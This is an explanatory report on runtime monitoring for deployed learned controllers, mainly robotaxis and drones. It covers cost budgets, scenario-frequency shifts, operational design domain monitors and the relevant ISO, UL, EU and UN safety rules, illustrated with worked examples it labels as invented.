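# Runtime monitoring of operating conditions and scenario frequencies for deployed learned controllers

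## What does a certified cost budget promise, and under which conditions?

A learned controller is a policy, trained from data, that chooses a machine's actions, such as the steering and braking of a driverless taxi or the arm movements of a warehouse robot. The training often uses reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. The policy's behaviour depends on a large number of fitted weights, so nobody can tell whether it is safe by reading its code. Developers therefore run it through many trips or tasks, count what goes wrong, and seek approval based on the average.

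That average depends on the conditions the machine encountered during the test. Runtime monitoring means checking, while the machine is operating, whether the assumptions behind its approval still hold, and a component that does this is called a runtime monitor. One assumption is that the machine stays within the conditions its designers had in mind. Another, which gets less attention, is that those conditions continue to occur in roughly the proportions assumed in the test.

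### Episodes, costs and the budget

An evaluator records a safety cost, a number that measures unsafe outcomes, for each episode, which is one bounded piece of operation such as a trip or a task. The cost can be as simple as 1 if the vehicle breached a protective distance and 0 if it did not, or it can be a running total. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) uses simulated navigation tasks in which an episode lasts up to 1,000 time steps and every violation at every step adds to the total.

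Constrained reinforcement learning looks for the policy that earns the most reward while its expected cost stays within a limit:

maximise E[R] subject to J = E[C] ≤ d

Here R is the total reward of an episode, C is its total safety cost, and d is the cost budget, the highest expected cost per episode that the approval allows. E is an average over all the episodes that might occur, so it depends on the operating conditions. In the version of the problem set out in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the average is over the starting states and the random disturbances during an episode. If some starting states become more common, J can change even if the policy stays the same.

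A budget on average cost also does not limit the cost of any single episode. Tetteh and Fleming give the example of a policy that incurs no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its mean cost of 10 is within a budget of 25, but one episode in ten has a cost of four times the budget. They measured a similar gap on a navigation task, where policies trained with constrained policy optimization, a standard method, had a mean cost of 19 against the same budget of 25, while the worst tenth of their episodes averaged 139. A policy can also meet its budget in expectation and still take isolated unsafe actions within an episode, as *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. An authority that worries about the worst trips has to set a separate limit for them. Tetteh and Fleming do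 so by requiring the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes to stay within the same budget d.

### Expected cost as a weighted sum

To see how J depends on conditions, divide all episodes into scenario classes, such as heavy rain or roadworks, so that each episode falls into exactly one. (A wet trip through roadworks needs a rule, or a class of its own.) Let p_i be the frequency of class i and c_i the controller's mean cost in that class. Then

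J = Σ p_i c_i

with the p_i adding up to 1. The frequencies describe the world in which the controller works. The mean costs describe how the controller copes with each part of it. The set of frequencies under which someone showed that J stays within d is the certified profile.

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose nearly the same sum as a basis for regulation. For the camera of an automatic braking system, they multiply the failure probability under each kind of disturbance by an "exposure weight", the estimated frequency of that disturbance in use. They require the total to stay below a limit that a public authority sets in advance. Unlike the frequencies of scenario classes, which do not overlap, these weights need not add up to 1, because sensor noise is always present and glare can occur at the same time.

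The scenario frequencies affect the sum only if the mean cost per episode, c_i, differs between scenarios. *When and How Severely* (2026) examines the failures of a learned driving model under perturbed input and sorts them by severity. The two most severe bands contained 11.8% of the failures at stop signals, 8.8% at intersections, and 2.9% in plain lane keeping. These percentages measure how severe failures are once they occur, so they are not mean costs per episode, but they do suggest that the c_i can differ widely.

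Weighting test results by expected use is much older than learned controllers. In *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, Musa (1993) described the operational profile, a quantitative account of how people will use a system, and proposed that developers divide their effort accordingly. A later slide by Musa (1999) gives the example of a telephone service in which 18% of operations are answered voice calls without a pager, 17% are unanswered ones, and 15% are fax calls. A certified profile is an operational profile with a safety cost attached to each line. Software engineers also knew that profiles become outdated. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) applies the idea to autonomous vehicles and recommends updating the profile after deployment by counting how often each class of input occurs across a fleet.

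### An invented robotaxi service

This example uses a fictitious robotaxi operator and made-up figures. The operator's trips fall into four scenario classes. The safety cost of a trip is 1 if the car breached its protective distance and 0 otherwise, so a mean cost of 0.030 corresponds to 30 breaches per thousand trips. The cost budget is d = 0.010.

| Scenario class | Certified frequency | Mean cost | Contribution to J |
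|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | 0.80 | 0.002 | 0.0016 |
| Heavy rain | 0.12 | 0.010 | 0.0012 |
| Roadworks | 0.06 | 0.030 | 0.0018 |
| Unlit signals | 0.02 | 0.080 | 0.0016 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.0062 |

The controller stays well within its cost budget, even though it is forty times as likely to breach the protective distance at unlit traffic signals as in ordinary traffic. This is possible because unlit signals are rare, occurring on one trip in fifty. Those trips contribute as much to J as the eighty per cent of trips that are ordinary.

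### What the certificate covers

The table treats J as known. In practice, an evaluator has only a sample of N test episodes and uses it to compute an upper bound U that is at or above the true J at a stated confidence. The controller passes if U ≤ d, so the certificate bounds the average cost, with a margin for sampling error.

For costs of 0 or 1, *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses the Clopper–Pearson bound. After k failures in N episodes, the bound at 95% confidence is the failure rate at which k or fewer failures would have a 5% chance of occurring. With no failures, it is roughly 3/N. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives 13.9% after 20 trials without a failure and 5.8% after 50. Getting the bound below the invented budget of 0.010 would take 299 episodes without a failure.

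The invented controller has J = 0.0062, so an evaluator who runs 10,000 episodes should expect about 62 breaches. With 62 breaches, the 95% upper bound is a little under 0.008 and the controller passes. With 1,000 episodes and six breaches, the bound is about 0.012, and the same controller fails because there are too few episodes to show that it meets the budget.

Costs that can take many values are harder to certify. Hoeffding's inequality needs only the range of possible costs, but this generality makes its margin wide. Even on the 10,000 episodes above, it would add 0.012 to the observed mean and push the bound past the budget. GS and colleagues applied it to the average reward of their policies, where the range is much wider. For one policy with a measured average of 26.45, they got a guaranteed minimum of −273.54, which is correct but too loose to help anyone decide whether to deploy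 the policy.

All these bounds require the test episodes to be independent of one another and drawn from a single fixed distribution. GS and colleagues could meet this condition by resetting a simulator to a fresh random state before every episode. It is harder to meet on real roads. *Physical AI* warns that trials share set-ups and operators, and *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) notes that driving data cluster by route and weather. For example, a thousand trips through one storm provide less information about heavy rain than a thousand trips spread across many storms.

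The fixed distribution is the certified profile, and the bound is not guaranteed for any other. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) models autumn–winter and spring–summer operation of autonomous vehicles as two probability distributions over the same set of scenarios, each with its own unknown failure probability. Evidence from one season supports a conclusion about the other only under an extra assumption, such as an assessor's stated confidence that the new season is at least as safe as the old. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity* similarly restricts its results to the intervals between significant software updates or changes of environment, and *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) treats a move to another country as a change in the failure rate.

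GS and colleagues also show that a policy certified under one set of conditions can fail badly under another. One of their navigation policies failed in 2.87% of 10,000 episodes under nominal conditions, with an upper bound of 3.28%, well below the permitted 5%. When they added random noise to its sensors and actuators, it failed in about 68%. They count an episode as failed if the policy misses its goal or exceeds its safety budget, and since the average reward fell to almost nothing, many of these failures were probably missed goals. The certificate remained true for the noiseless case but guaranteed nothing under noise.

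### Leaving the design domain, and staying inside it

Engineers call the conditions to which a vehicle's safety claims apply its operational design domain (ODD). SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016, defines the ODD as the operating conditions in which a driving automation system, or one of its features, "is specifically designed to function". These include restrictions on weather, place and time of day, and requirements that certain kinds of traffic or road features be present or absent.

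Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, considers this wording too loose for engineering because J3016 doesn't define "operating condition" or "restriction", and replaces it with a set-theoretic definition. The operational domain covers the physical surroundings in which vehicles travel, described by attributes such as road type, speed or the presence of pedestrians. A particular vehicle's ODD is the subset of that domain where every statement in a finite list about those attributes is true. In Shakeri's example, the statements are that the road is a motorway, no pedestrian is present, and the speed is below 60 km/h. Each statement is true or false at a given time and place, and an ODD exit occurs when any of them becomes false.

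The University of York advises developers to show that a vehicle operates safely within its defined conditions and detects when those conditions no longer hold. This covers ODD exits. But Shakeri defines an ODD as a set, which has no frequencies, so an ODD can specify whether roadworks are permitted but not whether they should make up 6% or 60% of trips. The certified profile does include frequencies, and the cost budget depends on them.

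The promise can therefore lapse in two ways. In an ODD exit, the machine meets conditions that the approval excluded. If the invented operator's ODD rules out snow and it starts to snow, the sum for J has no term for snow, because nobody measured a mean cost for it. In a scenario-frequency shift, the machine meets only permitted conditions, but their proportions have changed. The mean costs may all still be right, but the weights on them are out of date.

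Suppose that, some months after approval, the city digs up its main roads and its power supply becomes unreliable, so roadworks become twice as common and unlit signals five times as common.

| Scenario class | New frequency | Mean cost (unchanged) | Contribution to J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | 0.66 | 0.002 | 0.0013 |
| Heavy rain | 0.12 | 0.010 | 0.0012 |
| Roadworks | 0.12 | 0.030 | 0.0036 |
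| Unlit signals | 0.10 | 0.080 | 0.0080 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.0141 |

Expected cost is now 0.0141, about 40% over budget. The operator should expect 141 breaches per 10,000 trips, whereas the certified profile implied 62 and the budget allows 100. The controller is the same and drives no worse than before in any class. The increase comes from a change in how often each class occurs, which can't be detected from any single trip. Every trip is inside the ODD, so a monitor that checks each trip against the ODD would raise no alarms.

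The runtime monitor that Levy and Perl describe would not trigger a fallback either. It responds when conditions move outside the certified input domain, for instance in extreme weather, but here only the exposure weights have changed. Levy and Perl call for fresh certification when the operational domain changes, but someone still has to decide whether more of the same roadworks counts as such a change.

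A shift in scenario frequencies changes J by the sum of each class's change in frequency multiplied by its mean cost. Many shifts are therefore harmless, and a mild season with more ordinary traffic would lower J. The hypothetical operator's certified cost is 0.0038 below budget. If trips moved only from ordinary traffic to unlit signals, that margin would be gone once unlit signals reached about 7% of trips. Training a controller to handle a range of mixes can widen the margin but not make it unlimited.

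The mean costs c_i can also change. If the rain within the heavy-rain class grows heavier, or a new type of barrier appears at roadworks, one of the c_i rises while the scenario frequencies stay the same. This is a within-class shift, and counting scenario classes will not reveal it.

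## What do ISO 21448 and UL 4600 require once a system is in service?

ISO 21448 and UL 4600 deal with keeping a vehicle's approval valid after launch. ISO 21448, from the International Organization for Standardization, covers hazards that arise when every part works as built. UL 4600, from the American body UL Standards & Engagement, covers the argument that a vehicle is safe and the evidence for it. Both call for the manufacturer to keep collecting evidence in service. The standards are voluntary, but European and United Nations regulators now use much of the same vocabulary.

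### Hazards without a fault

*Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448:2022) defines the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) as the absence of unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies". Some are insufficiencies of specification, where the designers never specified what the vehicle should do in a certain situation. Others are insufficiencies of performance, where a sensor or an algorithm isn't good enough for the task. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers broken parts. The 2022 edition is the first and still the current one, though ISO has marked it for revision.

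The unlit traffic signals in the invented robotaxi service are a SOTIF problem because everything on the car works when a power cut darkens a junction. If the designers never specified that the car should treat a dark signal as a stop sign, the specification is insufficient. If they did specify it but the camera software fails to detect the unlit signal, the software's performance is insufficient. The dark signal is the triggering condition, which turns a latent weakness into hazardous behaviour. Someone gets hurt only if another road user is in the way and nobody manages to avoid the collision.

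ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four areas by whether developers know of them and whether they are hazardous. Developers want as many scenarios as possible to be known and harmless. For known hazardous scenarios, they can change the system, restrict what it does or hand control to someone else. They have to find unknown hazardous scenarios first, and the standard has a separate clause on evaluating the residual risk from these. Unknown harmless scenarios matter little for safety.

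The search for triggering events may never finish. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) warn that these events may have a heavy tail, with so many different rare ones that finding enough of them before launch would cost too much.

This classification does not depend on how common a scenario is. An unlit signal is a known hazardous scenario whether it occurs on 2% or 10% of trips. Frequency matters at the next step, when developers decide how much risk may remain.

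### Where exposure enters the validation target

An acceptance criterion sets the tolerable level of residual risk, for example a maximum rate of injuries. A validation target is the amount of evidence that would show the criterion is met, such as a number of test trips without a hazardous event. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs EU approval of fully automated vehicles, requires manufacturers to define acceptance criteria and derive validation targets from them. Manufacturers must take into account available data on accidents and on the performance of competent, careful human drivers.

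To get from one to the other, engineers usually split the rate of harm into factors. For a single triggering condition, a simple version is

injuries per trip = p × c × h

where p is the exposure, meaning the share of trips on which the condition occurs, c is the chance that the car then behaves hazardously, and h is the chance that this injures someone. If A is the highest acceptable injury rate from this condition, the car may behave hazardously on at most

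c ≤ A / (p × h)

of the trips on which the condition occurs.

Suppose the invented operator accepts one injury per million trips from unlit signals, and one in 4,000 breaches of the protective distance causes an injury. If unlit signals occur on 2% of trips, the limit on c is 0.20. The controller breaches the protective distance on 8% of those trips, so it passes. If unlit signals occur on 10% of trips, the limit falls to 0.04 and the controller fails. It fails whenever unlit signals occur on more than 5% of trips.

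The validation target also changes. A controller that never commits a breach would need 14 test trips past unlit signals to show at 95% confidence that c is below 0.20, and 74 to show that it is below 0.04. The invented controller could not meet the second target with any amount of testing, because its true breach rate is twice that limit.

The validation target therefore depends on an exposure estimate. If that estimate becomes outdated, so does the target, even though the test results are still correct.

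ISO 21448 continues to apply once a system is in service. Its official abstract mentions activities during operation that are needed to maintain SOTIF, and clause 13 covers them. The clause lists "topics for observation", followed by a process for evaluating and resolving issues. ISO's free previews include only the headings of clause 13, so it is unclear from them whether the standard requires rechecking exposure estimates.

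### A safety case that field data can contradict

UL 4600 starts from the safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a product is safe for a particular use in a specified environment (UL Standards & Engagement, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023). The first edition appeared in April 2020. The third, from March 2023, added autonomous trucks and is listed as the most recent in the American National Standards Institute's shop.

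Fratrik and Nneji (2020), of the safety company Edge Case Research, explained UL 4600 to a mining-safety group as three linked questions: what "safe" means, why the developer thinks the vehicle is safe, and where the data are. The standard lists hazards that a developer might have forgotten, but it does not set a pass mark for driving. It requires the safety case to cover the whole life of the vehicle, including maintenance and incidents. The safety case must also cover what happens when the vehicle leaves its ODD, because the developer can't assume that it will always stay inside.

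A safety performance indicator (SPI) is a measured quantity with a threshold that tests a claim in the safety case. Some SPIs count losses, such as crashes and injuries. Others, such as counts of near misses, give earlier warning. Fratrik and Nneji also include SPIs that check whether the assumptions in the safety case are true and whether field data match what the developer expected. When an SPI crosses its threshold, the developer has to find the root cause, which may lie in the training data, the testing or the operating procedures, and correct the vehicle or the safety argument.

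Most published work on safety performance indicators (SPIs) concerns how a vehicle drives. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, summarises a European Commission paper from October 2026 that tested several indicators on recorded human driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832. These indicators can show that a vehicle is getting into dangerous situations, but not whether it is driving worse or meeting harder conditions more often.

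### An SPI for unlit signals

The invented operator claims in its safety case that expected safety cost is at most 0.010 per trip. That claim depends on the certified profile, in which 2% of trips encounter an unlit signal. The operator could state the assumption in the case as "unlit signals occur in at most 3% of trips" and test it by counting how many of the last 1,000 trips encountered one. A count above 30 would set off an alarm.

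The threshold needs to be above ordinary variation but below the level of real danger. If unlit signals rose to 3%, replacing ordinary traffic, expected cost would rise only from 0.0062 to 0.0070, so the alarm would come well before expected cost reached the budget. If the true frequency is still 2%, the count over 1,000 trips will average 20 and exceed 30 by chance a little more than 1% of the time. A window of 100 trips would react faster, but about 14% of windows would contain more than three unlit signals by chance. These figures assume that trips are independent, but power cuts darken many junctions at once, so the true false-alarm rate would be higher.

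When unlit signals jump to 10% of trips, as in the invented city, the rolling count passes 30 after roughly 140 trips. But a single SPI would miss the doubling of roadworks, so the operator needs one for each costly class. Suppose the operator sets each threshold at 1.5 times the certified frequency: 18% for heavy rain, 9% for roadworks and 3% for unlit signals. If all three frequencies were at their thresholds, expected cost would be 0.0083. The controller stays within budget as long as the three assumptions hold and the mean costs within each class have not changed.

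If the car's camera overlooks dark traffic signals, the car will also fail to count them, so the SPI will look better the more signals the camera misses. The operator should compare its count with an independent source, such as the power company's record of outages.

### Launching before the evidence is complete

Koopman and Wagner base their case for deployment on this sort of feedback. They argue that even a developer with 100 million miles of recorded road data will have missed many events that each occur once in 100 million miles. If such events arrive at random, each has a 37% chance of being absent from the data. Out of a hundred different events of this kind, about 37 would be missing. Together, the missing events would occur about once every 2.7 million miles, so a large fleet would soon encounter them.

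Only operating at scale can remove that uncertainty, but a developer can't justify operating at scale while it remains. Koopman and Wagner's approach, Positive Trust Balance, requires less confidence at launch and more monitoring afterwards. The developer must still show that *expected* safety is acceptable, and must have tested as far as is practicable, followed rigorous engineering methods and built a strong safety culture. It must also commit to responding to SPIs, including near misses, without waiting for crashes to accumulate. Koopman and Wagner explicitly reject setting a low safety standard at launch and relying on later updates to fix the bugs.

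The hypothetical controller failed its 1,000-episode test because the upper bound, 0.012, was over budget, although the estimate, 0.006, was within it. Under Positive Trust Balance, its developers might launch it based on the estimate and use service data to narrow the gap between the estimate and the bound.

But the public then bears the risk from the remaining uncertainty. If the true breach rate were 0.012 per trip, the next 9,000 trips would bring about 108 breaches where the budget allows 90, and the pedestrians involved never agreed to help measure that rate. Koopman and Wagner acknowledge that the outcome could be unacceptable. In their defence, delay also harms people if the vehicles are safer than human drivers, near misses can reveal a problem before anyone is hurt, and a small pilot limits how many people are exposed.

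The strength of that defence depends on whether the promised feedback materialises and who checks it. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, warned in comments to the US road-safety regulator that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" without independent assessment. This concern is stronger for Positive Trust Balance, where a promise of future monitoring replaces some of the evidence at launch. The feedback also has to cover the right quantities. For example, a developer that tracks near misses but not scenario frequencies will not learn that the mix of scenarios has changed until near misses increase.

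### What other standards and the UN rules add

ISO 34503, published in 2023, provides a common way to describe an ODD in terms of scenery, environmental conditions and moving objects. The standard does not cover monitoring, but a monitor needs such a description to check against, and an operator could use the same attributes to define scenario classes.

ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2024), goes further into operation. The November 2024 draft covers systems that drive themselves under limited conditions, with or without a human ready to take over. It includes a clause of requirements and recommendations for vehicles in operation, and another on the developer's assumptions about things outside the driving system. The public preview lists both clauses without their text.

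UN Regulation 157 applies to automated lane keeping, where a human driver must be available. When the car is about to leave the conditions in which the system is permitted to operate, the system signals the driver to take over, and it begins a manoeuvre to stop safely if the driver doesn't respond.

The EU's 2022 regulation covers vehicles that may have no driver, and its ODD requirements are more detailed. The driving system must recognise when any ODD condition is no longer met, anticipate exits, and bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state, at the boundary. The conditions it must recognise include rain and snow, fog, light, time of day, lane markings and road category. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), an amendment on automated parking, lets a car continue if a brief positioning error made it appear to have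 left its ODD, once the car has confirmed that it is still inside. It also requires a process for assessing planned changes to the ODD.

The newest rules are two parallel texts on automated driving, which the United Nations' vehicle-regulation forum approved in June 2026. Regulation 185, made under a 1958 agreement on vehicle approvals, is not yet in force. According to a notice from the United Nations (2026) dated 30 July, it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months. Global Technical Regulation 26, made under a 1998 agreement to which the United States belongs, does not bind a country until that country brings it into national law. A country may decline to do so if it gives its reasons in writing, according to *Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global* (2026) from the US regulator, the National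 Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

Both texts rely on a safety case more than on a single performance threshold. Manufacturers must also conduct "continuous performance monitoring and reporting" (UN News, 2026). Consumer Reports describes three types of reports in the draft: prompt notice of critical occurrences, short-term reports on significant ones, and periodic reports on broader trends. It asked NHTSA to go further in any American version by requiring each report to record whether the vehicle was outside its ODD, and by collecting exposure data such as miles driven.

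### Does any of them require tracking scenario frequencies?

The publicly available requirements discussed here include explicit, detailed duties to monitor ODD limits, but none explicitly requires an operator to track how often permitted scenarios occur. UL 4600 comes closest, but only indirectly. If a safety case relies on a certified profile, the profile is one of its assumptions, and SPIs are meant to test assumptions. A developer who never writes the frequencies down has no such assumption to test. An assessor should therefore ask for the profile to appear in the safety case by name, with a threshold for each class that contributes much to the expected cost.

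The EU regulation comes close to covering how often situations occur, but still leaves a gap. It defines unreasonable risk as an *overall* level of risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations, and an overall level depends on the mix of situations. It also requires manufacturers to manage safety over the vehicle's lifetime as "new traffic scenarios" arise, but an increase in familiar roadworks is not a new scenario. The list of events that a vehicle must record includes emergency manoeuvres, collisions and stops in a minimal risk condition, each with a time and position, but not uneventful trips through roadworks. An authority with only those records could count the problems at roadworks but not the trips through them. Annex III, which covers assessment and in-service reporting, could require further data.

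One proposal for guidance on the UN rules would replace "the rate of hazardous event occurrences" with "hazardous event exposure" in the explanation of when a performance problem creates unreasonable risk, and would delete a reference to exceeding overall thresholds for hazard exposure. It is summarised in the *ADS guidance and interpretation document* of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the work. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) separately proposes that manufacturers judge such problems by their frequency and severity within the declared ODD. Both proposals concern how often hazards or failures arise. Those rates would eventually rise in the invented city, but the operator could learn of the dark signals sooner by counting them directly.

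The guidance could not create a duty to do so in any case, because it is meant to explain the regulations without adding obligations. New requirements would have to come from the second phase of the UN work, whose agenda includes ODD descriptions, in-service monitoring and early-warning metrics. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the working group has until January 2029 to deliver its proposals.

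## How can a controller tell that it is leaving its operational design domain?

The EU's 2022 regulation requires a driverless vehicle to recognise when it leaves its ODD and to anticipate the exit. Engineers therefore have to turn a written list of conditions into software that checks them while the vehicle is moving. *Navigating the landscape of operational design domains* (2025), a survey of ODD research, found many open problems and few established methods. Some engineers generate this software from a formal specification, others train it on simulated failures, and others design it to forecast the exit.

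### From a written list to working checks

A developer first has to decide which attributes to list. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, choose them by working backwards from hazards. Their example is an automated valet, which drives a car from a drop-off point to a parking space. They start with the hazard that the car fails to detect an object, and trace the events and conditions that could lead to harm. They list rain, fog, snow, lighting and the angle of the sun because these can affect detection, and the road surface because it can affect braking.

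Each attribute then needs a signal the vehicle can read, and some signals combine several measurements. Torens, Gupta and colleagues, in *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems*, cite an ODD language that defines light rain by both droplet size and rain rate. In their work on drones, they had to match each attribute by hand to a column in the flight log. The ODD gave altitude in metres above the ground, but the log gave it in millimetres above sea level. Practitioners interviewed for *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023) also had trouble finding suitable conditions to check, partly because it was unclear how a model's confidence relates to whether it is right.

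ODD limits often come from the data used to train the model. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance start with limits based on an industry guide, then refine them with decision trees (chains of yes-or-no questions about measured values) fitted to simulation results. A person still has to check the resulting rules, which can conflict. For one combination of light, fog and sun angle, the published rules place every speed above 43.79 km/h outside the ODD but also permit speeds above 56.64 km/h if the rain is light enough.

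A warning has to come before the limit, because sensors make errors and vehicles take time to respond. For an attribute that must stay above a limit L, the warning level is

W = L + e + r × t

where e is the largest measurement error, r is the fastest rate at which the condition worsens, and t is the time the vehicle needs to respond. Suppose the invented robotaxi's ODD requires visibility of at least 150 metres. If the sensor can be wrong by 20 metres, fog thickens by at most 2 metres per second, and the car needs 15 seconds to find a safe place to stop, it should warn at 200 metres. This margin has a price, because cars will sometimes stop in fog that the ODD permits. It also fails if the car drives into a dense fog bank and visibility drops faster than r.

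| Condition in the invented ODD | Signal | Limit | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Fog sensor | At least 150 m | Below 200 m |
| Rain | Rain sensor | At most 30 mm/h | Above 24 mm/h |
| Location | Satellite position and map | Inside service area | Within 200 m of the edge |
| Snow | Camera and thermometer | None | Rain below 2 °C |
| Standing water | Camera and city flood alerts | At most 10 cm deep | Flood alert on the route |

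Under Shakeri's definition, every statement in the ODD must be true, so a single failed check means the vehicle has left the ODD. A missing reading must also count as a failure because, as Torens and colleagues point out, nobody can establish that the vehicle is inside its ODD if no working sensor can determine an attribute. Combining checks also raises the false alarm rate. If each of the five checks independently gives a false alarm on one trip in 1,000, the combined monitor gives one on about five trips in 1,000.

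### Compiling a formal specification

A formal specification states conditions precisely enough for software to translate them into a working monitor. Researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) and their partners use RTLola, a language for checking streams of measurements as they arrive. Torens and colleagues applied it to a drone that uses a camera and a learned detector to check whether anyone is standing on the landing spot. The ODD requires an altitude of 20 to 50 metres, a speed of at most 10 metres per second, and pitch and roll within 10 degrees of level. The altitude limits match the training images, since people look too small from higher up and too large from lower down.

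An engineer enters the limits in a graphical tool, which exports them as a structured text file. A script then turns each limit into a trigger, a condition that produces a message when it becomes true. Altitude has four triggers: violations below 20 and above 50 metres, and warnings below 25 and above 45. In the finished code these become 200, 230, 205 and 225 metres, because the log measures height from sea level. A drone climbing vertically at the permitted 10 metres per second would cross the five-metre warning margin in half a second, too little time for a human pilot to respond.

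The monitor flagged an altitude violation in logs from real drone flights. The researchers also tested it on simulated flights of a Boeing 737, using a script to push the aircraft outside its limits. They report no rates of false or missed alarms. An altitude trigger is simple enough that it should fail only if the reading, the conversion or the limit is wrong, so the more important question is whether the limits are set correctly.

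In *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) tested a detector on images from twelve drone flights over mannequins. Some flights stayed within the operational design domain (ODD), while others left it by climbing to 80 metres, flying at 15 metres per second or tilting the camera by 45 degrees. The researchers labelled 587 randomly chosen images and compared the detector's performance on all of them with its performance on those taken inside the ODD.

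| Images | Share of people detected | Share of detections that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| All flights | 51% | 74% |
| Inside the ODD | 87% | 96% |

The detector was much more reliable inside the limits. But the test had no flights planned for an altitude between 50 and 80 metres, so it can't show whether 50 metres is the best upper limit. Even inside the ODD, the detector missed 13% of the people, and a monitor that checks only the limits gives no warning of those misses. The monitor was not yet connected to the autopilot and displayed its results to an operator on the ground.

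Limits on single measurements can't express the order of events, such as a car cutting in and then braking. DLR's *Scenario-based Monitoring* describes prototypes that address this by generating monitors from Traffic Sequence Charts, a formal notation for how a traffic situation develops. One proposed use is to hand control to a driver or operator when current conditions are outside the ODD.

### Learning a monitor from simulated failures

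Sometimes nobody knows a controller's limits well enough to write them down. A black-box controller, for example, may handle glare and wet roads separately but fail when they occur together. Hazem Torfah and colleagues have developed a way to learn the monitor from simulated failures. Their method uses VerifAI, an open-source toolkit for designing and analysing systems with learned components, which Torfah, Junges and colleagues present in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*.

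An ODD can be defined by the controller's behaviour instead of by a written list. *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees* (Cluitmans, 2025), a bachelor's thesis that adapts an existing method, gives that method's definition. A record of everything the vehicle's sensors have observed so far belongs to the ODD if the controller is certain to satisfy its safety rule for the next d steps, whatever the true situation behind the observations. This condition is strict. If a shallow puddle and a deep one produce the same sensor readings and the deep one is dangerous, those readings are outside the ODD.

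*Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes how to train a decision tree to predict when a controller will violate a safety rule. Engineers write the rule in a formal language and run the controller in a simulator to see when it breaks the rule. The rule can refer to facts available only in the simulator, such as the exact distance to an obstacle, but the tree is trained to predict violations from signals that a real vehicle would have. The engineers then look for counterexamples, runs where the tree predicted wrongly, and use them to guide further simulations and retrain the tree.

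Cluitmans tested a version of this on a simulated car approaching a parked one, in three scenarios of increasing complexity. The monitor had to predict a collision d steps ahead, and the car braked whenever the monitor raised an alarm. A missed alarm is a collision the monitor failed to predict d steps earlier, and a false alarm is an alarm raised when no collision would have followed. But once the car has braked, it is hard to tell whether it would have crashed otherwise. Cluitmans therefore measured the share of runs with an alarm and the share with a collision, and also counted late alarms, since a car can crash while it is already braking.

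In simple scenarios, the monitor kept collisions very rare with a stable alarm rate. In more complex ones, the decision tree overfitted to accidental features of its training runs, and the alarm rate became very high compared with the collision rate. A low collision rate alone is weak evidence that a monitor works well, because one that always raised an alarm would also prevent most collisions.

False alarms would be a bigger problem in service, where danger is rarer than in a simulator built to produce it. Suppose one trip in 1,000 is heading for a collision, and a monitor catches every such trip but also raises a false alarm on 2% of the others. It would produce about 20 false alarms for every correct one.

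### Forecasting the exit

A forecasting monitor estimates how likely the vehicle is to leave its ODD in the near future. Ríos Insua, Caballero and Naveiro (2021), in *Managing driving modes in automated driving systems*, designed one for cars whose driver can take over. At each time t it calculates

P(G_{t+k} ∉ 𝒢 | D_t)

where G_{t+k} stands for the ODD attributes k steps ahead, 𝒢 is the set of permitted values, and D_t is all the data so far. If this probability passes a lower threshold, the car gives a standard warning. If it passes a higher one, the car gives a critical warning and compares the expected results of staying in automated mode and handing over. A typical forecast looks ten steps of half a second ahead, or five seconds.

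In the simplest version, each attribute drifts at random and the sensor adds noise, so the forecast centres on the latest estimate and becomes less certain further ahead. Suppose the invented robotaxi estimates visibility at 180 metres, and its forecast for five seconds later has a standard deviation of 15 metres. If the forecast follows a bell-shaped distribution, the chance of visibility falling below the 150-metre limit is about 2%. If noisier readings double the standard deviation to 30 metres, the chance rises to about 16%. The same visibility estimate can therefore trigger a warning on one day and not on another, depending on how uncertain the forecast is.

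Ríos Insua and colleagues take the thresholds as given, but the operator can derive one from the loss caused by an unnecessary response, a, and the loss caused by a missed exit, b. If responding prevents all of b, the car should respond when p × b > a, or p > a/b. If b is 20 times a, the threshold is 5%, and the car would respond to the second forecast above but not the first.

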